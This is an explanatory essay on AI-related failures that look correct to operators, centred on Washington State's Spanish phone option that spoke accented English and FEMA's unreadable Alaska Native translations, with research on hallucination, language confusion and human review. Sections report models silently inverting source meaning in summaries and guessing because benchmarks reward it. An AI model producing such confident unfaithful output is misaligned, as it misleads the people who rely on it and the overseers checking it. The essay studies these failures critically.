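# AI failures that look correct to an operator who does not check

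## What it means for a failure to look correct

Some AI failures go unnoticed because the system delivers a finished product in the expected format, and the organisation running it assumes the product is sound. *Washington roasted for using AI feature with heavily accented English* (Attanasio, 2026) reported that, for months, callers who chose Spanish on the Washington State Department of Licensing's phone line heard an automated voice speaking English in a strong Spanish accent. One caller, Maya Edwards, was less surprised by the voice than by the fact "that nobody checked it", according to OPB's *Washington state couple seeks licensing help in Spanish* (2026).

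A failure looks correct when the output has the right form and the operator accepts it, but the affected person does not get what they need from it. For example, a voice answers, a letter arrives, or a clinical note fills its template. The operator is the organisation or person who runs the system and is responsible for what it produces. The affected person may be a caller, a patient, an applicant or a reader. Much of the trouble starts because these are often different people, so the person who could fix the fault does not run into it.

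Engineers had terms for most of this long before language models. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a service failure as an event in which the delivered service deviates from correct service. A system can fail by violating its specification, or by meeting a specification that did not properly describe what the system was for. For example, a phone line could satisfy an instruction to "use a Spanish voice" while speaking English. In his slides on the same taxonomy, Laprie also sorts failures by whether they raise a signal. A crash usually does, because the program stops and somebody complains or gets paged.

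An error that the operator sees and tolerates is also different from one that looks correct. For example, a clinic may know that its dictation software misspells drug names and pay a secretary to correct them.

Language models can make a failure look correct by turning an error message into prose. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents eight weeks of failures in a personal-assistant system that ran about 40 scheduled jobs and sent the results to its owner by chat. Once, a logging bug stored a web error page where the system expected news items. A language model that later processed the page wrote an industry analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had never happened (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models). The system delivered the analysis as a routine digest, and every automated test had passed. Wu calls this behaviour "fail-plausible".

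A person reading the output noticed about 70% of the system's silent failures, even though the system had 4,286 software tests. The failures had lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. The percentage may not apply to other systems, because it comes from a single system whose owner classified the incidents with an AI assistant's help.

For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had an AI model label 100,000 English-language conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. The model marked 63% as containing some failure, and in 79% of those the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. Monitoring that relied on complaints, corrections or angry words would have caught 12%.

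That 79% needs some care because most of the conversations contained only one user message, which left no later message to complain in. Among longer conversations, the share fell to 50%. A user who gave up and left may also have noticed the problem. Whether the user noticed makes little difference to an operator who watches complaint figures, since a disgusted user who leaves quietly looks the same as a satisfied one.

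When Potts and Sudhof gave 2,000 of the old prompts to four newer models, the failure rate dropped from 41.7% to under 10%, but most of the remaining failures were still invisible by their definition.

### Fluency and faithfulness

Fluency is how natural and well formed an output is, whether or not it is true to its source. Faithfulness is whether the output conveys what the source says, with nothing changed, added or lost. A reader can judge fluency from the output alone, but needs to have the source and understand it to judge faithfulness.

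*Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025), a study of how ordinary users rely on imperfect translations, includes examples of such failures. In one, "Subí al tercer piso" ("I went up to the third floor") is translated as "Take it to the third floor." In another, a sentence about several small screens ("pantallas chicas") becomes "There were several girls in glasses." Both English sentences are grammatical, and nothing in either reveals the mistake.

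The distinction has a neat mathematical form. Call the source text x and the translation y. *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation* (2024) equates fluency with p(y), the probability of y as a piece of text in its own language. It equates accuracy, which is close to what faithfulness means here, with p(x|y), the probability of the source given the translation. Bayes' rule ties them together:

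p(y|x) ∝ p(x|y) × p(y)

A candidate translation can score well overall because p(y) is high, even when p(x|y) is mediocre. "Take it to the third floor" is a very likely English sentence but a poor translation of the Spanish.

The same paper reports that accuracy and fluency rise together across a collection of texts, but that among translations of the same sentence, the more fluent ones tend to be less accurate. This helps explain why smooth prose fools people. An operator who has learned from experience that fluent translations tend to be accurate is right in general, but that rule can fail when the choice is between a fluent translation of a sentence and a clumsier, more exact one. *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score* (2025) found this tradeoff for every measure of accuracy it considered.

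Most popular automatic metrics for scoring translations give more weight to meaning than to fluency, according to *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025). Users may do the opposite. In a small pilot study, *Fluency Over Adequacy* (2018), they reacted more strongly to clumsy wording than to wrong meaning.

Developers begin by training a language model to match the distribution of a huge body of text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) showed that this training produces errors even if every sentence in the text is true. The paper relates generating text to a simpler task, sorting statements into valid and invalid. Any language model can be used as a rough sorter by counting a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a high enough probability. The paper proved that the model's rate of producing errors is at least about twice its rate of sorting mistakes,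 minus some correction terms that are often small. Where a model cannot sort valid statements from invalid ones, it will therefore produce falsehoods.

A model can learn to tell correct spelling from incorrect because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays have no pattern to learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. Its wrong answers will still be properly written dates. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* explains that the training text contains only examples of fluent language, with no statements labelled true or false.

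Hallucination is the usual name for content with no basis in the source or in fact. Later training could in principle teach a model to answer "I don't know", and a model that always gave that answer would make no errors of this sort. But most of the tests that developers compete on give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model scores higher on average if it guesses when it is unsure.

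All this applies better to questions that a model answers from memory than to translation or summarising, where the input contains the source. A model can still be wrong when it has the source, though. Kalai and colleagues asked one model how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3.

A model that isn't missing any knowledge can still produce unfaithful output when a document conflicts with what it has learned. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* by writing 940 pairs of documents. The documents in each pair shared a template, but one made a claim that agreed with what models have learned and the other made a conflicting claim. When given a plain request for a summary, every model they tested was less faithful to the conflicting documents, by between 3.8 and 32.3 percentage points, and larger models tended to show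 larger gaps.

The worst outcome was "silent inversion", a summary that reports the opposite of the source with no hint of the change. In one openly available model, Tulu-3 70B, silent inversions of safety-related documents rose from 6.2% to 46.9% after a round of training on preferred and rejected answers. Hedged summaries, which might have made a reader suspicious, rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%. Zahraei and colleagues designed the documents to provoke inversions, and the models summarised the agreeable versions almost perfectly, so the figures are a poor guide to the average office memo. They are more worrying for clinical notes, which should record a patient's account even when it conflicts with medical knowledge.

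### Who is in a position to notice

These failures come in three types, and the type largely settles who could catch them.

Wrong-language output is output in a language other than the one requested. The person who receives it notices at once, but the operator may never find out. For example, a company that runs a Spanish phone line may never hear it respond in the wrong language, because the company has no reason to call the line itself.

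An unfaithful translation changes the meaning of the source, but its language is correct. Often the operator can read only the source and the affected person can read only the translation, so nobody can compare the two unless someone brings in a reader of both languages.

The remaining type is a summary or report with no true source, such as a note of an illness the patient never had or a reference to a book that does not exist. The operator can usually read the whole text, but someone has to check the patient's record or a library catalogue to find the evidence against it.

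### What a check needs

Organisations that use AI often say that a person reviews the output. This review is useful only if the person actually examines the output, has the skill and the source material to judge it, and what they find changes the outcome.

This is a simplified version of the account in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), which argues that a human overseer is effective only with causal power over the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and the intention to do the job properly. An overseer whose stop button does not work lacks causal power. The paper's example for self-control is a person who supervises a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against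 it, makes checking even harder.

Automated checks can also pass without examining anything. Wu found 67 that had been running on blank text for months and reporting no problems.

A little arithmetic shows how much these conditions matter. Let N be the number of outputs, e the share that are wrong, r the share that someone reviews, and d the chance that a reviewer spots an error in an output they review. The expected number of errors that get through is

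N × e × (1 − r × d)

Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs and 2% are wrong, which makes 200 errors. Reviewers look at 10% of the outputs, so they meet about 20 of the errors, and they spot half of those. They catch 10, and 190 pass. More review helps only as far as the reviewers can see:

| Share reviewed (r) | Chance of spotting an error (d) | Errors caught | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
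| 10% | 50% | 10 | 190 |
| 100% | 50% | 100 | 100 |
| 100% | 90% | 180 | 20 |
| 100% | near 0 | almost none | about 200 |

In the bottom row, the reviewer cannot read the language. The operator can truthfully say that a person reviewed every output, but nearly all 200 errors still go out.

The formula rests on two optimistic assumptions. The first is that someone corrects every error a reviewer spots. If they correct only half, 5 of the 10 errors caught in the first row remain. The second is that r and d are independent, but a reviewer with ten times as many outputs to read will probably read each one less carefully.

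A worse problem is that the operator doesn't know e or d. In the first row, the reviewers read 1,000 outputs and report 10 errors, so the system appears to be wrong 1% of the time, half the true rate. In the bottom row, they report almost no errors, so the system appears nearly perfect. A review can find no errors because the system is excellent or because the review is useless. To tell which, someone has to test the reviewers on outputs whose errors are already known. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) similarly calls for failure rates in general to come from tests with known error rates or from logs of failures that someone caught in time; public incident records will not supply them.

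### Which failures reach the public record

Seven cases from government, medicine, consulting and consumer products show how such failures happen. In each, the output had the right form, somebody responsible let it through, it went into real use, and a public record describes what went wrong. Together, the cases cover all three types of failure. In some, the cause is unknown or AI's role is disputed. The cases are not a random sample, and they cannot show how common these failures are, because only failures that somebody noticed are published.

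Even when someone notices a failure, it may never be publicly recorded. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) lists six filters between a harm and an entry in a public incident database. Someone must be able to detect the harm and then recognise it as an AI failure. A record must exist and survive, and it must reach a person who reports it. The database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definition of an incident. If each filter let through half of the harms that reached it (an invented figure, for illustration), one harm in 64 would enter the database.

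According to Mengesha and colleagues, a shocking chatbot reply that goes viral in the United States is likely to pass the filters, but slow or subtle harm to marginalised or remote groups is unlikely to, especially where no institution keeps a record. A mistranslated benefits letter to a small language community would be among the harms least likely to be included.

When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents and the OECD's monitor held 9,218. The AI Incident Database draws almost exclusively on English-language media, and *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) warns that such records typically reflect reporting behaviour more than how often incidents occur. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which used 1,901 incidents to examine what companies disclose, also notes a tilt towards large, English-speaking firms. Even a rising count is hard to interpret, since it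 could mean more harm per use, more use, or more journalists covering the subject.

Wu's collection has the same gap on a smaller scale. It includes only incidents whose owner had found the failure and written up its cause, so any failure still undetected when the study closed is missing from the 22 incidents.

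## Washington State: the Spanish phone option that spoke English

In the summer of 2025, Maya Edwards's husband, a Mexican citizen who speaks English and Spanish, called the Department of Licensing while applying for a Washington driver's license. According to Attanasio, who covered the case with the Associated Press, he pressed 2 for Spanish because the wait for an English-speaking representative was long. He heard the accented English voice.

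On 29 July 2025 Edwards posted a TikTok video of a call, but few people watched it. In February 2026 she called again, found that nothing had changed, and reposted the video. It drew about two million views this time, and reporters began calling the line. The Spokesman-Review's *Couple asks Washington Department of Licensing for Spanish speaker* (2026) describes a test call on Tuesday 24 February that confirmed Edwards's account. Later that day the department added a recorded message in English acknowledging problems with the language options.

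The accented voice was still in use on Thursday, when an AP reporter heard it say, "Your estimated wait time is less than 'tres' minutes", with only the numbers in Spanish. The department announced on Friday 27 February that it had fixed the fault. That was 213 days after Edwards posted her first video, so the fault lasted at least that long, unless it stopped for a while and returned.

How the department fixed the problem is less clear. StateScoop's *Washington state agency removes AI with Spanish-accented English from phone system* reported that its reporter called on Friday and found no foreign-language options, and that the English menu sometimes looped endlessly. Gizmodo's *Washington State Residents Pressed 2 for Spanish* also reported no Spanish option on Saturday. But KIRO 7's *WA Dept. of Licensing responds to Spanish accent ‘glitch’* reported that later calls reached working Spanish.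 These reports are consistent if the department removed the options and later restored them, as it had said it planned to do.

The reports also describe the other language options differently. The Spokesman-Review found that they were in English too, and the department's first statement referred to "some self-service options" in the plural. AP tried some of the other languages and heard no other accented voices. Both accounts could be accurate if the other options played English in an ordinary American voice.

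The stakes of any one call were probably low. The menu gave recorded answers to general questions, such as the call centre's hours, and the Washington State Department of Licensing meant it to offer them in 10 languages outside business hours, according to Lenzi in *Spanish option malfunctions on DOL phone line, plays accented English instead*. The waiting time that AP heard suggests the fault also affected people queueing for a representative. The department's *Language Access Plan* promises those callers a free telephone interpreter, but they had to get through the menu first. The Migration Policy Institute estimates that about 263,000 Spanish speakers in Washington have limited English, but how many of them called during those months is unknown.

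### How a Spanish voice comes to speak English

A text-to-speech system turns written words into audio without translating them. The operator supplies the text and separately chooses the voice that reads it. The software expands digits and abbreviations into words, determines how the words should sound, and generates the audio in the chosen voice. It normally follows the number and pronunciation rules of the voice's language.

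If an operator gives a Spanish voice the text "Your estimated wait time is less than 3 minutes," the software pronounces words like "minutes" by Spanish rules, and a listener hears English with a Spanish accent. The digit 3 has no letters to pronounce, so the software says the Spanish word for it, "tres".

AP's journalists reproduced the Washington voice with Polly, Amazon's text-to-speech service. They tried it because the department had told them that Amazon provided the phone platform. Polly's "Lucia" voice, which imitates the Castilian Spanish of Spain, matched what callers had heard.

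According to AWS's *Specifying another language for specific words*, Polly reads all text in the voice's own language unless the operator tags some words as belonging to another. An Italian voice reading "Mi piace Bruce Springsteen" pronounces the singer's name as if it were Italian. If the name is tagged as English, the same voice says it in English with an Italian accent. The Spanish numbers in Washington therefore suggest that the English text had no tag, since a tagged "3" would presumably have been read as "three".

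Other companies that use Polly knew about this problem. Plum Voice's *Amazon Polly TTS Engine*, a guide for businesses that build phone menus, warns that Polly will not translate English prompts and that a mismatch between the language of the text and the language of the voice often produces accented speech. An operator who wants a greeting in two languages has to write it in both.

The menu software might not have raised an alarm either. The department uses Amazon Connect, AWS's call-centre product, in which an operator builds a menu out of blocks. One block sets the voice and its language for everything that follows, as AWS's *Flow block* explains, and another holds the text to read aloud. According to AWS's *Flow block in Connect Customer*, "Success" in that second block means that the audio played, while "Error" covers problems such as a missing file, an unsupported audio format or a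 text of more than 6,000 characters. English text in a Spanish voice triggers none of the listed errors. The department's setup may have differed from these general instructions, but a menu built this way would have logged the Washington prompts as successes.

### Whether this was an AI failure

The department told KIRO 7 that the "technical glitch" appeared to be "the result of a configuration change" by its own staff, and that it was still evaluating the cause. It made the change while expanding the service to nine additional languages, part of what it called the most complex call-centre transition in the state. In its statements that week, the department did not say exactly what the staff had changed, when they had changed it, or whether anyone had listened to the result.

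Gizmodo guessed that somebody had mistaken text-to-speech software for translation software and pasted in English text. The department did not reply when asked to confirm this. The evidence also fits a different mistake, in which the Spanish text existed and the configuration change pointed the menu at the English version. In that case the option might have worked until the change.

On either account, this was a human setup error. The voice read out the text it received, and no model selected the language. A better voice model would have read the same English text. There is little evidence that the AI component malfunctioned, although StateScoop reported a widespread presumption that a "poorly supervised" AI system was responsible. This case probably doesn't belong in a count of AI model errors.

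The department described the system as newer, AI-driven technology. Callers who pressed 2 for Spanish got English. By Avižienis and colleagues' definition, this was a service failure, whoever made the mistake.

The setup-error view seems right about the cause, but the technology still mattered because Polly, which could not flag the problem, took the place of a person who would have noticed it. If the department had hired a Spanish-speaking actor to record the menu and handed over an English script, the actor would almost certainly have asked about it.

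### When a model picks the wrong language

Language models can also produce text in the wrong language when nobody has made a setup error. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) named this problem language confusion. It can affect a whole response, some of its lines, or single words. The researchers tested models in 15 languages and used software to identify the language of each line of the answers. An answer passed only if every line was in the right language.

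The results varied enormously by model and language:

| Model | Prompt in Spanish | Prompt in Korean | English prompt asking for another language (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 98.3% | 0.0% | 30.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.0% | 100.0% | 81.4% |
| GPT-4o | 99.3% | 100.0% | 92.4% |

Llama 3, a model from Meta, never answered a Korean question entirely in Korean, while its successor always did. An operator who tested Llama 3 only in Spanish would have missed this failure. The last column shows results for the setup closest to how a business might run a multilingual service, with one set of English instructions to reply in the customer's language. All three models did worse there, though some of those prompts were also much longer.

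These figures are now out of date, and later work has measured smaller slips. In *Language Confusion Gate*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) counted answers containing characters from a script that did not belong in them. In a translation test of models from 2025, GPT-5-Chat inserted stray Chinese or Japanese characters in 0.57% of answers and stray Latin letters in 0.67%. The rates were 0% and 0.35% for Claude Sonnet 4, and 2.27% and 5.07% for Qwen3-235B, a model from the researchers' own company, Alibaba. This kind of test cannot detect English in place of Spanish, because the two languages share an alphabet.

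Zhang and colleagues also looked at why the slips happen. A model writes by scoring every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary and then sampling from the high scorers. The researchers examined points where a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, was liable to switch languages. A token from the right language was among the top three 99% of the time, but a token from the wrong language had the top score 57% of the time.

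Part of the reason lies in how the model calculates the score. Let h be the list of numbers that represents the text so far, and eᵢ the list that represents token i. Then

score of token i = ‖h‖ × ‖eᵢ‖ × cos(h, eᵢ)

The cosine measures how well the token fits the context. The term ‖eᵢ‖ is the length of the token's vector, which is the same in every context, so a token with a long vector can get a high score even where it fits less well. Tokens from languages with plenty of training text tend to have longer vectors. In Qwen3-8B, about 10.7% of Chinese and Japanese tokens had vectors among the longest 5% in the vocabulary, compared with 0.14% of tokens from low-resource languages, which have little digital text to train on. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that vector length cannot be the whole explanation, because models also mix up English and Chinese, and tokens from both languages have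 long vectors.

A model can do well on other tasks and still answer in the wrong language. In *When English Isn't the Best Teacher*, Philippy, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran the 2024 benchmark on small models and found no consistent link between how well a model's skills carried over between languages and how often it answered in the wrong one.

Speech recognition has a version of the same fault. Whisper, a widely used speech recognition model from OpenAI, selects one language before writing a transcript. *Phonological Interference in Multilingual Speech Models* (2026) tested it on recordings of people who switch between two languages. In one set of recordings, Whisper usually translated speech in the other language into the selected one. A reader of the transcript would see smooth text in a single language, with no sign that the speaker had switched.

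Labels can also fail to match content in a model's training data. In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), Radford and colleagues introduced Whisper and reported that it translated Welsh much worse than they had expected from its large amount of Welsh training data. They inspected the data and found that most of the supposed Welsh was English audio with English captions. Language-identification software had labelled the audio as Welsh, so the model was trained on it as Welsh speech with English translations. As in Washington, the label and the content came from separate places, and somebody had to look at the content to find the problem.

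### What the call centre's figures would have shown

The Washington State Department of Licensing's *WaTech 2025-27 IT Addendum Survey* (2024), part of a budget request, indicates what the department measured. Its call centre received 1.8 million calls in the 2024 fiscal year. The department wanted to raise the share of calls it answered from 82% to 97% by 2030, to have 120,000 customers a year use self-service, and to take seconds off the average call. None of these targets concerns the language a caller hears, though the department may well have tracked other things internally.

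Such figures would have looked normal throughout the 213 days. Calls to the Spanish option connected, the voice answered, the prompts played to the end, and the line stayed up. The department might even have recorded a Spanish speaker who hung up as a self-service success, depending on how it counts calls.

A rise in hang-ups would have been hard to see because the call centre was already losing so many calls. In the 2024 fiscal year, 160,000 callers who wanted a representative gave up or lost the connection because the queues were full. At that rate, the call centre would have lost about 93,000 callers over 213 days. If 20 Spanish speakers a day had hung up because of the accented voice (an invented number), they would have added about 4,300 to that total.

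Measuring whether callers get what they called for is better, but it can also miss language faults. *τ-Multilingual* (Ray, dos Santos Paiva et al., 2026) tested voice agents, AI systems that hold a spoken conversation and carry out tasks, in 4,500 simulated calls across six languages. The agents completed nearly as many tasks in Spanish as in English. Grok completed the most tasks in every language but scored lowest for the quality of its language and speech, and about a fifth of its utterances contained a material audible error. The simulated callers, unlike human callers, worked from transcripts of the agent's words, so a garbled voice could not stop them from finishing a task.

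A single test call would have exposed the Washington fault. If a fault affects a share f of calls, the chance that at least one of k test calls runs into it is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

The setup error seems to have affected every caller who chose Spanish, so f was about 1, and one test call was enough to reveal it. The tester hardly needed to know Spanish, since any English speaker would have noticed that the voice was speaking English. A Spanish speaker would be needed only to check whether a menu that was in Spanish gave the right information.

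Language confusion in a model is harder to catch by phone because it affects only some calls. If it affects 1% of them, a tester who makes ten calls has about a 10% chance of encountering it, and would need to make about 300 for a 95% chance. Software such as automatic language identification is better suited to checking that many calls, although that was the tool that mistook English for Welsh.

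## Alaska: disaster-aid documents their readers could not understand

Any English speaker who called the Washington line could hear what was wrong. In Alaska, however, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) paid for translations into languages that the staff who received them apparently could not read. There is no evidence that AI produced the text FEMA received in 2022, but the case is a useful comparison because someone who buys an AI translation into a language they don't know is in the same position as FEMA was.

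The remnants of Typhoon Merbok damaged homes and fishing camps along Alaska's west coast in September 2022. FEMA hired Accent on Languages, a company in Berkeley, California, to translate instructions for claiming aid into Central Yup'ik and Iñupiaq. About 10,000 people speak Central Yup'ik, also called Yugtun, and about 3,000 speak Iñupiaq. Julia Jimmie, a translator at the public radio station KYUK in Bethel, tried to read the Yup'ik versions. "They were Yup'ik words all right, but they were all jumbled together," she later told High Country News.

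KYUK's *Lost in translation*, the investigation that exposed the problem, reports that the English phrase "State News Desk" was translated into supposed Yup'ik that meant "when she said so, the dog ran farther off from the curtain." A passage about the Small Business Administration became a remark about drawing a line on the ice. Thiessen (2023), in *‘Your husband is a polar bear, skinny’*, quotes another passage about a man who will go hunting very early and bring back nothing, with the word "Alaska" in the middle.

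Gary Holton, a linguist who had spent 20 years documenting Alaska Native languages, searched an online archive for the phrases and got "hit after hit". The phrases came from stories and interviews that Ekaterina Rubtsova had recorded in the 1940s on Russia's Chukotka Peninsula, across the Bering Strait. The archivist at the Alaska Native Language Center thought the source was a 2011 edition of her texts. Somebody had apparently copied phrases and arranged them at random.

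The Iñupiaq documents were no better. One glossy brochure used the syllabic characters of Inuktitut, a language of northern Canada, although Iñupiaq uses a version of the Latin alphabet. At least two Inuktitut speakers told KYUK that they couldn't understand it either.

Accent's chief executive, Caroline Lee, did not explain to KYUK or Thiessen how the errors happened. The phrases match the Russian collection word for word, which suggests that a person copied and pasted them. Two years earlier, Liu, Dominé and colleagues had also written in *Central Yup'ik and Machine Translation of Low-Resource Polysynthetic Languages* (2020) that no machine translation tools existed for Yup'ik.

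### How the documents got past FEMA

Tom Kempton, a FEMA spokesman, told KYUK he had been suspicious from the beginning because the Iñupiaq text looked "hieroglyphic" to him. The translations still went to at least two radio stations and two newspapers, and onto FEMA's website. In October, staff from Alaska's congressional delegation received the Iñupiaq version at the largest annual gathering of Alaska Natives. The offices of two members told FEMA the translations had many problems, and FEMA took them down and hired an Alaska-based company.

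Kempton was suspicious of the text, but he couldn't read it, and it went out anyway. FEMA was also short of time because some translations had arrived up to two weeks late. High Country News reported that agency staff rarely double-check translations and that translation providers have no formal certification system.

A buyer who can't read the language can see that a document has arrived, that it is about the right length, and that the dates and web addresses look familiar. Holton thought the dates and addresses were about the only useful things in it. A fluent mistranslation can fool someone who knows the language, but these documents weren't fluent, so they could fool only people who didn't know it, including some of those responsible for approving them.

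### The refund, the investigation and the new rules

FEMA ended the contract in January 2023. It had agreed to pay $27,800, but Lee told High Country News that the agency had paid only $5,116.41 before the contract expired. Accent refunded $3,385.13, the part it had billed for Yup'ik and Iñupiaq. Alaska Public Media later found nearly $480,000 in other FEMA contracts with Accent, though it was unclear how much of that FEMA had paid (*FEMA under investigation after 'unintelligible' Merbok relief information was sent*).

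In September 2023 the civil rights office of the Department of Homeland Security, FEMA's parent department, told FEMA that it was investigating whether the agency had broken any laws or policies and whether it had "systemic problems" in how it worked with Alaska's Indigenous communities. High Country News covered the story again in 2025 and mentioned the investigation but no finding.

FEMA said no one was denied aid because of the errors. A spokesman for Alaska's emergency agency told Thiessen that the documents had caused no delays, since people could also get help in person, online or by phone. FEMA had approved about 1,300 people by January 2023, in an area where the storm may have affected 21,000. These statements and figures don't account for anyone who gave up on the instructions and never applied. Holton pointed out that many residents are bilingual and could struggle through the English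 version, so the practical harm may have been small, but nobody seems to have measured it.

The documents were also an insult, because the federal government was handing out gibberish labeled as Iñupiaq. Tara Sweeney, a former assistant secretary of Indian Affairs whose great-grandfather devised the Iñupiaq alphabet, said that her mother had been beaten at school for speaking the language.

FEMA told High Country News in 2025 that it now uses only "Alaska-based vendors" for Alaska Native languages and requires a second quality-control review of every translation. The second review will help only if the reviewer can read the language. FEMA (2024) also told its housing inspectors not to use automated translation, such as Google Translate, with disaster survivors except in "exigent circumstances".

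### Typhoon Halong and a company that uses AI

In October 2025 the remnants of Typhoon Halong hit the same region, displacing more than 1,500 people and killing at least one. On 21 October, the day before the federal government approved a disaster declaration, a Minneapolis company called Prisma International advertised for translators of Yup'ik, Iñupiaq and other Alaska Native languages. The company says on its website that its tools "combine AI and human expertise to accelerate translation", but clients can ask for human translators only.

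According to the advertisement, translators would use a computer-assisted translation tool. Such tools usually store glossaries and earlier translations, and some offer a machine-made draft, so the phrase doesn't show that AI would write any Yup'ik.

High Country News found that Prisma had contracted with FEMA more than 30 times in recent years, though apparently never in Alaska. The advertisement gave preference to people who had worked for agencies such as FEMA and who knew about the storm. A Prisma representative contacted Yup'ik speakers, including Jimmie, and described the company as a FEMA contractor.

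FEMA declined to say whether it planned to use Prisma in Alaska and did not directly answer questions about whether it has a policy on AI. Prisma did not answer requests for comment. FEMA's rule about Alaska-based vendors would seem to exclude a company from Minneapolis, unless hiring local translators satisfies it. In KYUK's *Halong highlights questions around use of AI for translating Indigenous languages*, Annie Rosenthal, the reporter who investigated Prisma, described concerns about what AI might do. Neither she nor her article identified a faulty AI translation from the Halong response, or any translation Prisma had made for it.

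### How well AI translates languages like these

Yup'ik is a low-resource language, so a model has little text to learn from. *Neural Polysynthetic Language Modelling* (2020) relied mainly on a Yup'ik Bible, which provided 59,575 sentences. Yup'ik is also polysynthetic, which means that speakers build long words from many parts, and one word can express what takes a whole sentence in English. The Bible's roughly 567,000 words took about 138,000 different forms, so each form appeared only about four times on average. The Bible would also give a model very little text about mortgages or mould.

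Published translation scores for Yup'ik and Iñupiaq are scarce, but there are recent ones for Inuktitut, a relative of Iñupiaq. Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026), in *BYOL*, compared general language models with Azure Translator, Microsoft's commercial translation service, and with a system they had built for Inuktitut at Microsoft. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation:

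BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of single words in the machine's version that also appear in the human one, p₂ is the share of two-word sequences, and so on up to four words. B is a penalty for translations that are too short. Scores usually run from 0 to 100.

| System | English to Inuktitut (BLEU) | English to Inuktitut (chrF++) | Inuktitut to English (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
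| GPT-4o, given five examples | 1.7 | 17.6 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5, given five examples | 5.6 | 29.2 | 14.8 |
| Azure Translator | 11.9 | 43.5 | 29.2 |
| Microsoft's purpose-built system | 16.3 | 45.7 | 32.8 |

By a common rule of thumb, a translation with a BLEU score under 10 is "almost useless", and it is "hard to get the gist" of one scoring from 10 to 19. Even the best system failed by that standard when translating into Inuktitut.

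The rule is probably too harsh here, though. If the machine gets one ending wrong in a sentence of four long words, a quarter of the words no longer match, and neither does the only four-word sequence. The chrF++ score also counts matching runs of letters, so it gives partial credit for a nearly correct word. The two translation systems score much better on it, and GPT-5 still scores far below them.

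Inuktitut also has an advantage in these studies that Yup'ik lacks. Much of the training text for Microsoft's system came from the proceedings of Nunavut's legislature, which exist in both Inuktitut and English, and so did two of the four test sets. On news articles, the system's score for translating into Inuktitut fell to 12.3, and Azure Translator's fell to 6.9.

GPT-5 is no longer a current model, but newer models still translate some languages less well than others. In *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026) tested commercial systems, including GPT-5.4, on pandemic-related text in 36 languages, none of them from Alaska. They called a system usable for a language if it scored above 30 on BLEU and above 45 on chrF++. About half of the languages that aid groups had marked as priorities had a usable system for translation into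 English, but only Khmer and Lingala had one for translation from English.

The tests used small, cheap versions of Gemini and Claude, so the best Gemini and Claude models may do better. But the difference between the two directions matters a great deal for an agency like FEMA, because it has to publish instructions in the affected person's language, and the systems are worse at translating into that language than into English. An English-speaking official who tests a system by translating something into English sees it at its best.

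A test result can also go out of date. Bansal and colleagues found that Google's chrF++ score for Somali into English dropped from 57.5 in 2023 to 37.1 in 2025, then rose to 59.4 in 2026. An operator who approved the service in 2023 would have had no obvious sign of the drop.

### Why so few people can check the result

The shortage of text in these languages makes them hard to translate and the translations hard to check. BLEU compares a machine translation with a human one, and thousands of languages have no test set of human translations. Some newer automatic scores are designed to compare meaning instead of wording, but Bansal and colleagues found that these scores do not adequately support many low-resource languages. An English-speaking buyer can read a back-translation, but it may rely on the same weak systems.

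*ELR-1000* (2025), a collection of recipes in endangered languages of India, tested six language models and used one of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as the judge. Gemini therefore scored its own translations as well as the other five models'.

Results are more encouraging for identifying the language, which is an easier task. In *Visibility as Survival*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to name the language of sentences in 20 Alaska Native languages. Without examples, it recognised 2 of 30 sentences in Central Yup'ik and 2 of 30 in Iñupiaq. After seeing 40 labelled examples from each language, it got all 30 right in both. A perfect score on 30 sentences is compatible with an error rate of nearly 10%, but a check with that error rate would still show that a whole document was in the wrong language.

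Such mistakes do happen between related languages. High Country News reported in 2023 that the US Election Assistance Commission's Yup'ik voter registration form was actually in Siberian Yupik, which has about a tenth as many speakers. When Bansal and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini for Kurmanji Kurdish, both produced Sorani Kurdish throughout. A language check could catch either error, but it would not show whether a sentence in the right language had anything to do with aid applications.

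To check a translation, the agency needs someone who reads the language well. The Alaska State Archives put the number of highly proficient speakers at 2,500 to 7,500 for Central Yup'ik and 500 to 1,500 for Iñupiaq, well below the usual totals. Only some of them will have translation experience, and after a storm some will be applying for aid themselves.

### Speed, accuracy and control of the language

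The best argument for AI translation is that without it, people may get no translation at all, or get it too late. Bansal and colleagues note that early in the COVID-19 pandemic, official health guidance was available only in languages with plenty of resources. One of them, William Lewis, had described building a Haitian Creole translation system in under five days in 2010. Bansal and colleagues argue that responders should use any system that is good enough for the task, whoever makes it.

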